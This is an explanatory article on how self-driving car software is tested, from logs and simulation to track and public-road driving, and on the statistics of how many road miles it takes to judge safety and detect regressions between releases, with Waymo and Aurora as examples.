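# Simulation and road testing in self-driving car development: how slow feedback from the road limits safety work

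## How self-driving software is tested

A self-driving car completes trips without a human driver. Its automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does all the driving within set conditions, such as particular cities, speeds and kinds of weather. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, carries passengers in such cars. By August 2026 they had driven more than 200 million miles with no human driver, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Aurora, another American company, runs driverless freight trucks and in 2020 published several plain accounts of how it tests its software.

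Engineers frequently change self-driving software to correct faults, add abilities and retrain its machine-learning models. From time to time they freeze a version, called a release, and put it on vehicles. A change that improves one behaviour can make another worse, which is called a regression. For example, a car that passes parked vans more readily after a change may also pass cyclists too closely. Much of testing is looking for regressions in behaviours that engineers did not mean to change.

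Developers can test a change on recorded data, in simulation, on a rig containing the car's hardware, on a closed track, on public roads with a safety driver, and in driverless service. Each kind of test is generally slower, more expensive and more realistic than the one before.

### The parts of a driving system

Perception turns raw sensor data into a description of the car's surroundings. Cameras supply colour and lettering, lidar measures distance with laser light, and radar measures speed and works through rain and fog. The software uses this data to produce a list of objects, each with a type, position and velocity, along with the lanes, signs and traffic lights. Mistakes in perception affect the later stages of the software. Aurora's *Online to Offline* (2020) reports that early versions of the company's software could mistake vehicle exhaust on a cold, rainy day in Pittsburgh for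 an obstacle, and the car would then brake or steer to avoid it.

Prediction estimates what other road users will do over the next few seconds. A car that slows and drifts towards the kerb may be parking, dropping someone off or about to make a U-turn, and the software has to allow for all three.

The planning software sets the car's path and speed based on the objects around it, forecasts of their movement, the route and the traffic rules. If a vehicle ahead is parking, the software might keep the car waiting behind it or steer the car past on the left.

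Control converts the chosen path into steering, throttle and brake commands. The right command depends on how the particular vehicle responds, so Aurora (2020) tested brakes, steering and throttle on a former naval airstrip in Alameda, California.

The boundaries between perception, planning and control are fading. *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes modular systems, which handle these tasks in separate modules, from end-to-end systems, in which a single neural network maps sensor data directly to driving actions. Waymo's design lies somewhere between. According to the company's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), Waymo trains the components together as one large model, but the model still produces explicit objects and road layouts, and a separate layer of software checks the paths it proposes. Srikanth Thirumalai,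 Waymo's vice-president of onboard software, argued in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks. He has a commercial interest in that argument, but the design does affect testing. Engineers can compare a modular system's list of objects with what was really there, but a purely end-to-end network produces no such list, so they can judge only its driving.

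### A change at the engineer's desk

Many changes to self-driving software begin with a problem on the road. In one case that Aurora followed from start to finish, a vehicle ahead of its test car suddenly pulled into a street parking space just after a turn. The test car hesitated instead of moving around it, so the operators took over and drove past to avoid holding up traffic. This is called a disengagement, which happens when the safety driver takes over or the system gives up control.

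Companies and regulators have defined "disengagement" differently. Aurora includes takeovers in which the operator disliked how the car was driving. California's old rule, section 227.50 of its vehicle regulations, covered failures of the technology and takeovers that safety required, and companies had to report them every year. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) dropped the requirement in 2026. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the old reports included precautionary and routine interventions and gave no meaningful insight into safety. Companies must now report takeovers that follow a malfunction serious enough to stop the system driving reliably. Engineers can still investigate individual disengagements to find problems, whether or not the total is a good measure of safety.

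A log is the recording of a drive, including the sensor data, the software's outputs and the vehicle's motion. Aurora's reviewers watched the log of the parking incident, confirmed the fault, and based 50 new simulations on the event. One reproduced the scene exactly, and others varied it, for instance by changing the speed of the parking vehicle. Each is a scenario, a description of a road, its conditions and the road users' actions over a short time, used as a test.

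Suppose an engineer edits the planning software so that the car commits to the manoeuvre sooner. The first tests are the kind any software company runs. Aurora's *Virtual Testing* (2020) describes unit tests, which check one small piece of code, such as the function that calculates velocity, and integration tests, which check whether that piece works with the code around it. New code has to pass all the relevant tests before it joins the main codebase.

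Engineers then test the software on recorded data. For perception, specialists label what was present in a log, such as a bicyclist moving at three miles an hour, and engineers measure how well the new software's output matches those labels. For planning, Aurora compares the path its software would have chosen with the path an expert human driver took in the same spot. The company runs the same tests with the same settings after every change, so it can check whether a new version passes more of them than the last. Passing more tests doesn't always make a version better, since it may pass ten that the last version failed but fail a more important one that the last version passed.

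### Open loop and closed loop

Comparing the software with a recorded expert driver is limited because the software's decisions do not change the view it receives next. If the software chooses to turn early, the next frame still shows the view from where the human drove. This is called an open-loop test. In a closed-loop test, the software's decisions move the vehicle, which changes the next view.

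Someone who watches a dashcam video and calls out "brake!" is in an open loop, because their response doesn't change what happens in the video. A driving game is a closed loop, so if they brake late, they hit the lorry ahead. The video is enough to test whether they notice hazards, but it takes the game to find out whether they oversteer, correct too hard and leave the road, because each of these errors builds on the one before.

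Sources define open-loop and closed-loop simulation differently. Waymo uses "open-loop simulation" for replays in which the surrounding traffic moves as recorded, "completely indifferent to your actions". *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026), a survey of 235 studies, defines a closed loop as one in which the system's actions affect the vehicle's motion and what the system observes next. By that definition, a simulated car that drives freely through a recorded scene is in a closed loop, even if the other cars don't react to it.

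### Simulation and hardware rigs

Closed-loop testing usually starts in a simulator. Kah Seng Tay of the start-up Drive.ai explained in Popular Science's *Self-driving car companies are racking up simulated miles. Here's why* that engineers can build a scenario by hand or convert it from a log. They can then make it harder by replacing a parked saloon with a bus or moving the parked vehicle further into the lane. Most scenarios are short and test one skill. Waymo's *Simulation City* describes a system that also generates whole journeys, up to an 11-hour truck run from Phoenix to Dallas, to test how the skills work together.

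Engineers classify these tests by which parts are real. In software-in-the-loop testing, the real driving software runs on ordinary computers and drives a simulated car in a simulated world. Hardware-in-the-loop testing adds physical equipment, such as the car's own computer or its brakes, and feeds it simulated inputs. In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, a whole physical car moves while some or all of its surroundings are simulated.

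| Test | Driving software | Onboard hardware | Vehicle | Road and traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software-in-the-loop | Real | Simulated or absent | Simulated | Simulated |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Real | Real, at least in part | Simulated | Simulated |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | Real | Real | Real | Partly or wholly simulated |
| Closed track | Real | Real | Real | Real road, staged traffic |
| Public road | Real | Real | Real | Real |

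The labels are loose, as Lambertenghi and colleagues point out, and two rigs with the same name may simulate different things. Axios' *To be safe in the real world, AVs must spend time in a virtual one* (2018) described a hardware-in-the-loop rig in which a simulator feeds a second machine, which runs the driving software as it would on the road and sends driving commands back to the simulator 30 times a second. In a vehicle-in-the-loop test, Funk Drechsler, Sharma and colleagues put a real test car on an empty track and connected it to CARLA, a driving simulator, so that the car physically reacted to simulated traffic.

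Hardware matters because software that works on a large server can run differently on the smaller computer in a car. An engineer interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026) said that models changed their behaviour after being converted for the vehicle, where delay and memory become important. At 30 miles an hour a car travels more than four feet in a tenth of a second, so a delay that short could make the new manoeuvre around the parking car start four feet too late on the road, even if it had passed every simulation on the server.

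### Closed tracks and public roads

On a closed track, the car, its sensors and the tarmac are real, and the developer decides what happens. Waymo tests new software at Castle, a 113-acre site on a former air force base in California, before releasing it to the fleet (Waymo, 2020). Popular Science reported that Waymo staff have thrown stacks of paper in front of the cars there and had actors jump out of portable toilets. Aurora stages a cyclist swerving to avoid an opening car door, using dummies in place of people.

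Track tests also check the simulator. If a simulated car stops from hard braking in a certain distance, the real one should too, and *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) gives this check as a use for the track. Before each start of driverless operations, Waymo compares simulated results with track results from the same software, according to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022). Such comparisons are meant to detect the reality gap, the difference between what happens in simulation and in the corresponding real situation.

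On public roads, the car also encounters people who are not following a script. At this stage a safety driver sits in the car. California expects the driver to monitor the surroundings, the vehicle and the driving system all at once, and to take over immediately when safety requires it. Waymo drove more than 2.7 million miles this way in San Francisco in one year, after simulation and closed-course tests (Waymo, 2022). The legal minimum is far lower. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules that require a company to test with a safety driver and then without one before it applies to run a commercial service. Each phase must cover at least 50,000 miles for light vehicles or 500,000 for heavy ones.

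A safety driver makes testing safer, but once the driver takes over, nobody can observe what the car would have done. Waymo's engineers therefore simulate the moments after the takeover to estimate whether a crash would have followed. Driverless service has no such takeovers, and Waymo says this exposes situations that human supervision and simulation may obscure. The logic is sound enough, though the claim favours Waymo, which has the most driverless miles. Driverless service also provides evidence about regressions. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025) explain in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* that Waymo compares a candidate release's predicted collision performance with that of earlier releases, based partly on how those releases performed in service.

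Few changes pass through all these places in order. Song and colleagues interviewed nine practitioners at nine companies in six countries and found that teams follow no fixed sequence and return to earlier kinds of test as the software and scenarios change. Nine people, seven of them already known to the researchers or their industry contacts, are not a representative sample of the industry, but Aurora's parking case followed a similar pattern. It began on the road, went back to the desk, and ended with the improved software on the road again, collecting new logs.

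### Feedback period and iteration time

How quickly engineers can repeat the cycle of changing and testing the software depends on two durations. The feedback period is the time from making a change to having enough evidence to judge its effect. The iteration time is the time engineers need to write the next change and get it ready to test.

Different kinds of tests give feedback at different speeds. In 2020 Aurora was running millions of virtual tests a day, and it pointed out that nobody could run thousands of road tests to evaluate a single change to the code. Webb and colleagues call road driving "relatively slow and expensive". The delay depends on what the engineer wants to know. A clumsy lane change may turn up on the first afternoon, but a failure that occurs once in many millions of miles takes far longer to find, and proving that it has become rarer takes even more miles.

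Suppose a team has a new version ready every two weeks, but it takes six months of road driving to establish whether a version has made some rare and dangerous event less likely. By then the team has written a dozen more versions, and the results may apply to software that the cars are no longer running. When the feedback period is longer than the iteration time, the engineers could wait for road results before each change, which would limit them to improving the car twice a year. They could continue without waiting, but they would be building each change on others that nobody has yet evaluated. Or they could look for quicker evidence in logs and simulators, but they would need some way of knowing how far to trust it.

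## How long the road takes to give an answer

The rarer an event is, the further cars have to drive to measure how often it happens. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, or one death in about 92 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock asked how many miles of driving it would take to show that self-driving cars were at least as safe as that. They concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars went into general use. The figures below come from the report (RR-1478), not the journal version.

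### When nothing goes wrong

The shortest test is one in which the event never happens. If the chance of a death in any one mile is r, the chance of driving a mile without one is 1 − r, and the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − r)ⁿ. When r is very small, this is almost exactly e^(−rn). A dangerous car can get through a short test by luck, but its chance of doing so shrinks as the test gets longer. To claim with confidence C that the true rate is below r, testers have to drive until the chance of such a lucky run has fallen to 1 − C:

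e^(−rn) = 1 − C

n = −ln(1 − C) / r

To show with 95% confidence that an event is no more frequent than a given rate, the cars have to drive about three times the average distance between events at that rate without having one, because −ln(0.05) is about 3. For a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that is 275 million miles without a death.

The 95% means only that cars as deadly as human drivers, or deadlier, would have at most a 5% chance of finishing the test without a death. The car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for individual components, and at that level 64 million miles would be enough, but a car exactly as deadly as a human driver would then pass half the time.

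Testing for more common events takes much less driving. Kalra and Paddock give 3.9 million miles for reported injuries, which occurred 77 times per 100 million miles, and 1.6 million for reported crashes, which occurred 190 times. These distances are all minimums because they assume that none of the events being tested for happens during the test. One death raises the requirement from 275 million miles to about 435 million, and a second raises it to about 578 million.

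### Why measuring a rate takes billions of miles

A test without deaths gives only an upper limit for the death rate. To estimate the rate, testers have to count deaths, and the count depends partly on chance. If the true average is x events, the actual number typically differs from it by about √x, or 1/√x of that average. A count of four could easily be off by half, while a count of 400 is usually within 5%.

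Kalra and Paddock calculated how many deaths it would take to estimate the cars' fatality rate to within 20%, with 95% confidence. After x deaths, the margin of error is 1.96/√x of the estimated rate, so a 20% margin requires (1.96/0.2)², or about 96 deaths. If the cars killed people as often as human drivers do, they would have to travel 8.8 billion miles to produce that many. Halving the margin of error would take four times as many miles.

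Showing that the cars are safer than people is also expensive if the improvement is modest. A car that is 20% safer would be involved in 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles instead of 1.09, and the test has to distinguish that small difference from chance. The formula is

n = λ × [(z₁ + z₂) / (λ₀ − λ)]²

where λ₀ is the human rate and λ is the car's. The value of z₁ sets the risk of a false positive, which here means declaring the car safer when it isn't. For a 5% risk it is 1.645. The value of z₂ sets the test's power, the chance that it detects a real improvement. For 80% power it is 0.842, and the answer is 11 billion miles. Testers who accept 50% power need only 5 billion, but a car that really is 20% safer then has an even chance of failing to show it.

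The distance needed grows with the inverse square of the difference between the two rates, so small improvements are extremely hard to show. Kalra and Paddock calculated that demonstrating that a car is 5% safer than human drivers would take 215 billion miles. They also treated the human death rate as fixed and exactly known, although it had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Allowing for uncertainty in the human rate would make the distances longer.

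### Turning miles into time

Kalra and Paddock imagined a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. This fleet would cover about 22 million miles a year, so 275 million miles would take 12.5 years and 11 billion would take about 500. The assumed fleet was generous for 2016, when Google had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode since 2009.

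Fleets have since grown much larger. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the notice that opened its investigation. At that pace, 275 million miles takes about 2.6 years.

The pace has roughly doubled since then. Waymo counted 170.7 million driverless miles through December 2025 and 271.3 million through June 2026. That is a little under four million miles a week, though part of the increase comes from adding Atlanta to the total. Waymo's own round figure for 2026 is over four million miles a week. In October, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the total had passed 300 million, according to *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 观点新媒体.

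At four million miles a week, 275 million miles takes about 16 months, but 11 billion still takes more than 50 years. A bigger fleet would shorten both times. However, these are miles in driverless service, with members of the public in and around the cars, so the developer gets most of the evidence after deciding that the software is safe enough to release.

### Detecting a regression in one release

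Engineers judging a release also need to know whether it is worse than the one before. If a company's cars scrape a parked vehicle once per million miles on average, and a new release doubles that rate, how far do the cars have to drive before the company can tell?

If scrapes happen independently and at a steady average rate, their number follows the Poisson distribution. When the expected number is m, the probability of seeing exactly k is

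P(k) = e^(−m) × mᵏ / k!

Over ten million miles, the company would expect 10 scrapes at the old rate and 20 at the doubled rate. To keep false positives to no more than 5%, it sets the warning at 16 scrapes. At the old rate, the probability of 16 or more is 4.9%, while the probability of 15 or more is 8.3%. At the doubled rate, the probability of reaching 16 is 84%, which meets the usual requirement of 80% power. The shortest test that meets both requirements is about nine million miles, so ten million is a fair round figure.

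A fleet that drives two million miles a week takes five weeks to cover ten million miles, and one that drives four million a week takes two and a half. This holds only if every car runs the new release. If a tenth of the cars run it, the wait is 50 weeks at the slower pace and 25 at the faster one.

The calculation depends only on how many events the company expects, so detecting a doubling in their rate takes about ten times the normal distance between events, however rare they are.

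| Event normally happens once in | Miles needed to detect a doubling | At 2 million miles a week | At 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 miles | 1 million | Under 4 days | Under 2 days |
| 1 million miles | 10 million | 5 weeks | 2.5 weeks |
| 10 million miles | 100 million | 50 weeks | 25 weeks |
| 92 million miles (a death, at the 2013 US rate) | 920 million | 8.8 years | 4.4 years |

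Road testing is quite good at finding regressions in common behaviour, such as awkward braking, but very slow at finding them in the rare events that matter most. This is one reason developers use simulation, where they can make those events frequent.

The scrape example is also optimistic. It assumes that the scrape rate doubles, which is a large regression. If the new release scraped parked vehicles only 20% more often, the company would need about 165 million miles to detect the increase, or 41 weeks with the whole fleet at the faster pace. The example also assumes that the company knows the old rate exactly. If it has to estimate that rate from the previous release's driving, it needs nearly 20 million miles on each release to detect even a doubling.

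A company that tracks 20 kinds of event, each with a 5% risk of a false warning, should expect about one false warning per release even when nothing has got worse. It can reduce false warnings by setting stricter thresholds, but then it needs more miles to detect real regressions.

### Why a software change weakens earlier evidence

All these calculations assume that the event rate stays the same throughout the test. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, point out that this assumption fits a "finalised" car in unchanging conditions, whereas companies normally update their cars while testing them. Miles driven before an update are evidence about software that the cars no longer run.

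The strictest response is to start counting again from zero. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) shows that the zero-event formula is also the stopping rule in ISO 21448, an international safety standard for road vehicles. If a car behaves dangerously enough before it reaches the required distance, the developer has to modify the system and begin a new test. The developer can't extend the old test, because repeated chances to pass would let unsafe cars through more than 5% of the time.

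Some data from earlier versions may still apply when most of the code in a new release is unchanged. A small edit to the route planner, for instance, probably leaves the brakes working as they did before. It is harder to tell what has stayed the same after engineers retrain a neural network, since training can alter responses that nobody meant to change. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that reusing data from previous versions is likely to be infeasible for machine-learned components, because people cannot explain their inner workings well enough to justify the reuse.

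Zhao and colleagues accept treating the rate as constant, but only as a first approximation. A car may have a relatively simple safety system, separate from its machine-learned software, that stops it when something goes wrong. If that system prevents most accidents, the overall rate may change little when the rest of the software changes. However, new driving software can make new kinds of mistakes, including some that the safety system cannot catch.

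### Carrying evidence across versions

Bayesian statistics offers a compromise between keeping all the old evidence and discarding it. An assessor begins with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before the test, and then updates it with the results. But if the test produces few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, and an assessor can rarely justify every detail of one.

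Zhao and colleagues use a method called conservative Bayesian inference, which needs only a partial belief. The assessor might be 90% confident, for example, that the failure rate is below some engineering goal. Many different priors fit that statement, and the assessor uses whichever of them leads to the most pessimistic conclusion. After n miles without a failure, the confidence that the true rate is no higher than a required limit p is then at least

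C = θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)]

where ε is the engineering goal and θ is the assessor's initial confidence that the car meets it.

In this example, the limit is the human death rate and the goal is a rate 100 times lower. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the car meets the goal needs 69 million miles without a death to become 95% confident that it is within the limit. One who starts at 50% needs 273 million, and one who starts at 10% needs 477 million. The 273 million figure is close to the 275 million from the zero-event formula, but the two tests are not equivalent, because the Bayesian 95% is the probability that the claim is true and the formula's 95% is not. Most of the reduction in mileage comes from the initial confidence, which has to be based on other evidence, such as formal checks of the safety system or simulation, so a misleading simulator would make the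 reduced mileage misleading too.

To carry evidence from one version to the next, the assessor adds a second belief about how the two failure rates compare. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, assume that conditions after a change are probably no worse than before. In their example, the software stays the same but the season changes. A car has driven in a city through autumn and winter, and the assessor wants to know how reliable it will be there in spring and summer. About 14% of scenarios are difficult in the colder months and 9% in the warmer ones, so the assessor is 90% confident that the car is at least as safe in the new season.

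Even with that assumption, the old evidence counts for much less than the new. In the example, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure were worth about 120 in summer. With 200 summer scenarios, adding the 1,000 winter ones raised the assessor's confidence from 84% to 90%. Further winter scenarios would add very little, because good results in winter don't reduce the assessor's 10% doubt about whether winter is a fair guide to summer.

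Zhao and colleagues leave software updates to future work, and these are harder to handle than a change of season. Weather records can support the belief that summer is easier than winter. But the road test was supposed to establish that a new release is no worse than the previous one, so the assessor needs separate evidence to assume it. The mathematics can handle a change of version, but it cannot supply that evidence.

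A company can also limit the risk while it still has little evidence by deploying its cars in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes this method, called confidence bootstrapping. Each period of safe driving supports a prediction about the next, so the company exposes few people to risk at first and expands as its confidence grows. The method helps most when the software stays the same for long enough to build up a record.

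### What Waymo's crash record can show

Waymo's latest comparison of its crashes with those of human drivers covers 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas up to June 2026. The human drivers' crashes are from the same areas, and Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference | Approximate 95% interval |
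|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer | 85% to 99% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer | 77% to 85% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer | 79% to 85% fewer |

Waymo's percentages imply about 3, 80 and 183 crashes. The intervals in the table are based on these counts and assume that crashes follow a Poisson distribution and that the human rates are exact. The interval for serious injuries is the widest because it rests on only about three crashes, while human drivers would have had about 58. Even at the pessimistic end of that interval, Waymo's rate of serious crashes is far below the human benchmark, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

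Errors in the comparison are a bigger concern than chance. People don't report every crash to the police, and Waymo adjusts the human figures for this only in the "any injury" category, which biases the other two comparisons against Waymo. But Waymo confirms serious injuries from police reports and marks a case as unknown if it cannot get the report in time, so its count of three could rise. The comparison also leaves out motorways, where Waymo has driven relatively little.

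Crash rates also need to be compared in the same units. American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 *crashed vehicles* per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Waymo counts its own vehicles in crashes, so its rate should be compared with the second figure. Using the first would make human drivers look much safer than they were.

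An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, reached a similar overall result with less data. Over about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, it found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). No one can make the same comparison for the other companies. Companies have to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless miles, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*.

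Averages like these can hide large differences. The IIHS data covered four cities from 2021 to 2024. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reported that in one of them, Austin, Waymo's crash rate was higher than that of human drivers. Waymo's own newer figures for Austin show 84% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, but they cover a different period and a different kind of crash. The benefit also varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

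Small samples can make the results look better than they are. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, where its cars had driven 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would average about two such crashes over that distance, and by the zero-event formula they would have a 15% chance of having none.

The same problem arises with software releases. Waymo's main comparison combines the driverless miles from all releases, and the company says that dividing them into smaller groups would reduce the statistical power. That is reasonable for measuring the effect of the service as a whole, but a bad release could go unnoticed in the total. Suppose the next release drove ten million miles and caused serious crashes as often as human drivers do, nearly 20 times as often as Waymo's cars have so far. It would add about two crashes to the existing three. Human drivers would have had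 60 crashes over the same combined miles, so Waymo's total of five would still be 92% lower.

Waymo assesses each candidate release separately before putting it on the road. It doesn't use the comparison to approve releases, but it later uses the crash record to check whether those assessments were sound.

Outsiders who try to judge individual software versions run short of data. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) grouped 648 reported crashes from June 2025 to April 2026 under three software versions. The paper estimates that Waymo's cars drove about 116 million miles in that time. An even split would give each version about 39 million miles, enough to compare the minor crashes that make up most of the reports. But at the rate in Waymo's own record, each version would have had fewer than 0.5 serious-injury crashes on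 average. Even a version that doubled the risk would have had about a 42% chance of having none.

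## What happens when software changes faster than the road can judge it

Removing a fault from a self-driving car takes six steps. First, a car has to encounter the situation that causes the fault (exposure), and someone has to notice that it behaved badly (detection). Engineers then work out why (diagnosis) and change the software (repair). They check that the change works and has broken nothing else (validation), then put the new version on the cars (deployment).

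More engineers and better tools speed up most of these steps. In 2020 Aurora was turning most disengagements into virtual tests "within a matter of days". But exposure depends only on how often the situation arises and how far the cars drive. Engineers who validate the repair on the road have to wait for exposure twice, once to find the fault and again to see whether it has gone.

Suppose a test fleet drives 50,000 miles a week, roughly what Waymo once drove with safety drivers in San Francisco. The table compares a common fault with a rare one. To validate a fix, the cars drive three times the average distance between occurrences of the fault without a recurrence, following the zero-event rule at 95% confidence. The engineering and deployment times are assumptions.

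| Step | Fault appears once in 10,000 miles | Fault appears once in 1 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 1.4 days | 20 weeks |
| Detection, diagnosis and repair | 1 week | 1 week |
| Validation on the road | 4 days | 60 weeks |
| Deployment | 1 week | 1 week |
| Total | Just under 3 weeks | 82 weeks |

If the engineers could do their week's work instantly, they would remove the common fault about a third sooner, but the rare one would still take 81 weeks.

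Even this is optimistic, since it assumes that engineers can diagnose a fault from a single case. If they need three, just encountering them on the road takes more than a year. Simon Burton, a safety director at the engineering company Bosch, warned in the University of York's *Are we nearly there yet* (2020) that it may be impossible to tell what state the software was in when it failed.

### How unjudged changes pile up

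A fleet that drives two million miles a week needs five weeks to detect a doubled scrape rate. If a team merges 20 changes in behaviour each week and each takes five weeks to judge, 100 changes are awaiting judgement at any time (20 changes a week multiplied by five weeks). Merging faster lengthens the backlog, so a team that merged 40 changes a week would have 200 waiting. If the test took an hour, a team merging 20 changes in a 40-hour week would have half a change waiting on average.

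The backlog matters most when something goes wrong. Suppose the cars start scraping parked vehicles twice as often, and one of the last 100 changes is the cause. The engineers can test a version with only the first 50 changes. If it still scrapes too many vehicles, the cause is among those 50, and otherwise it is among the rest. Each test halves the number of possible causes, so seven tests are enough for up to 128 changes.

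If each test takes five weeks of driving, the search takes 35 weeks, and the team merges another 700 changes in the meantime. If an hour of replaying recorded drives per test is enough to show the fault, the search takes one working day.

Running the seven road tests at the same time doesn't shorten the search, because the fleet still has to drive 70 million miles. Engineers could choose seven versions in advance whose combined results would identify the change responsible, but each version would get only a seventh of the fleet and would need 35 weeks to cover its ten million miles.

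Halving may also end at the wrong change. The ten-million-mile test misses a doubled scrape rate 16% of the time and gives a false warning 5% of the time, so the chance that all seven results are right is only about 46%. Halving also works only if engineers can separate the changes. They can usually leave out one edit to the planning code, but a retrained neural network may have no smaller piece to remove.

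### The cost of waiting and the cost of releasing

A team in this position can wait for the road results, release without them, or use a quicker measure that is less directly connected to crashes.

If the team waits for road results, it keeps each release on the cars for five weeks. That allows about ten releases a year with 100 changes in each, so any of 100 changes could have caused a bad result. Testing each change separately would identify the cause, but the team would get through ten changes a year instead of about 1,000. Waiting can also delay safety improvements. Waymo's cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. If a finished change would prevent a fifth of them, holding it back for ten million miles would allow one or two avoidable injury crashes.

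Releasing early puts improvements on the road sooner, but it also exposes passengers and other road users to any faults the earlier tests missed. If one change in 100 contains a serious regression that those tests miss, a fleet running 100 changes that have not yet been evaluated from road data has, on average, one such regression.

Tesla released the test version of Full Self-Driving early. The software steers and brakes while a human driver supervises. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said it was "impossible to test all hardware configs in all conditions" internally, according to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS, 2021). Tesla told customers that the software "may do the wrong thing at the worst time" and that they had to be ready to act immediately. Tesla therefore relied on the customer at the wheel as the safeguard, which is not possible in a driverless taxi.

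Brad Ideas' *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles* argues that the standard of proof is too high, because a developer only has to prove that its car is unlikely to be much worse than human drivers, not that it is slightly safer. Ruling out a rate twice the human one takes half as many miles as ruling out the human rate itself, or about 800,000 for reported crashes. But for deaths, it still takes 137 million miles without a death, and a new release may have to restart that count.

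Miles driven by the previous version support a safety claim about the new one less than one might expect. In an abstract example from Zhao and colleagues, version A needs 69 million miles without a death to support a safety claim, and the assessor is 80% confident that version B is safer than A. After A has driven those miles, B still needs another 170 million to support the same claim. B needs more miles than A because the assessor had separate grounds for believing that A met a strict engineering goal, but believes only that B is probably better than A. At 99% confidence, A's record can be enough without any driving by B, but the assessor needs other evidence to justify that confidence.

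### Aurora's case for virtual testing

Aurora chose to rely on quicker tests. In *Happy New Year!*, its chief executive, Chris Urmson (2020), wrote that the company's "initial thesis" was that virtual tools would allow quicker development than driving on the road. As evidence, he said Aurora's engineers were progressing "substantially more quickly" than a year earlier while driving fewer autonomous miles.

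The following month, Urmson (2020) said in *Aurora's 2019 California DMV Disengagement Report* that the company had now demonstrated the thesis. Aurora was running more than 735,000 virtual tests a day, over 100 times as many as in 2018. Its cars had driven 39,729 miles on California's public roads in 2019, 26,300 of them under manual control. They had 10.6 disengagements per 1,000 autonomous miles, down from 11.5 the year before.

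That is a fall of 8%, but it rests on very little driving. Over the remaining 13,429 miles, a rate of 10.6 means about 142 disengagements, and a count that small could easily be off by 23 in either direction. This gives a 95% range of about 8.8 to 12.3 per 1,000 miles, which includes the previous year's rate. There is also some doubt about the previous year's rate, because The Robot Report listed Aurora at 10.01 disengagements per 1,000 miles for 2018. By that figure, the rate went up slightly.

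Urmson described the two rates as similar and said this was "by design", because the cars had moved to harder streets. In a typical mile they met about three times as many vehicles and nearly ten times as many pedestrians as in 2018. A steady rate in much heavier traffic could well mean that the software had improved.

But the rate also depends on when operators choose to take over. *Defining Progress in 2020* (Urmson, 2020) distinguishes takeovers in response to something the car did from "policy" disengagements, in which operators take over before any situation the software hasn't learned to handle. Aurora's operators used to do this before left turns across oncoming traffic. Once the company decided that the software could make those turns, these disengagements disappeared. The drop reflects a new ability, but it is little help in judging how often the software made mistakes elsewhere.

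As well as changing its virtual testing in 2019, Aurora doubled the size of its engineering team and made two major hardware upgrades, both of which could have sped up development. A fair test would compare similar teams working on similar problems, one relying mainly on virtual tests and the other on the road, but Aurora had no such comparison. It also gave no calculation for its estimate that one virtual mile can be as insightful as 1,000 road miles.

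Urmson had also called it "misguided" to judge companies by their disengagement rates, and there are good reasons to agree. Fenwick's *Autonomous Vehicle Reporting Data is Driving AV Innovation Right Off the Road* (2020), an article from an American law firm, notes that a company can lower its rate by choosing easier roads. A company can also look bad because it tests an unfinished version in California while running a smooth service in Arizona, which didn't require the reports. If the rates are a poor measure of progress, they are also poor evidence for Aurora's thesis. The difference between an hour and five weeks is a better argument for it, provided that the hour-long test is accurate.

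### Larger fleets

The most direct way to gather enough road data sooner is to drive more. Waymo relies on this more than any other driverless company, and driving more has the advantage of measuring actual crashes.

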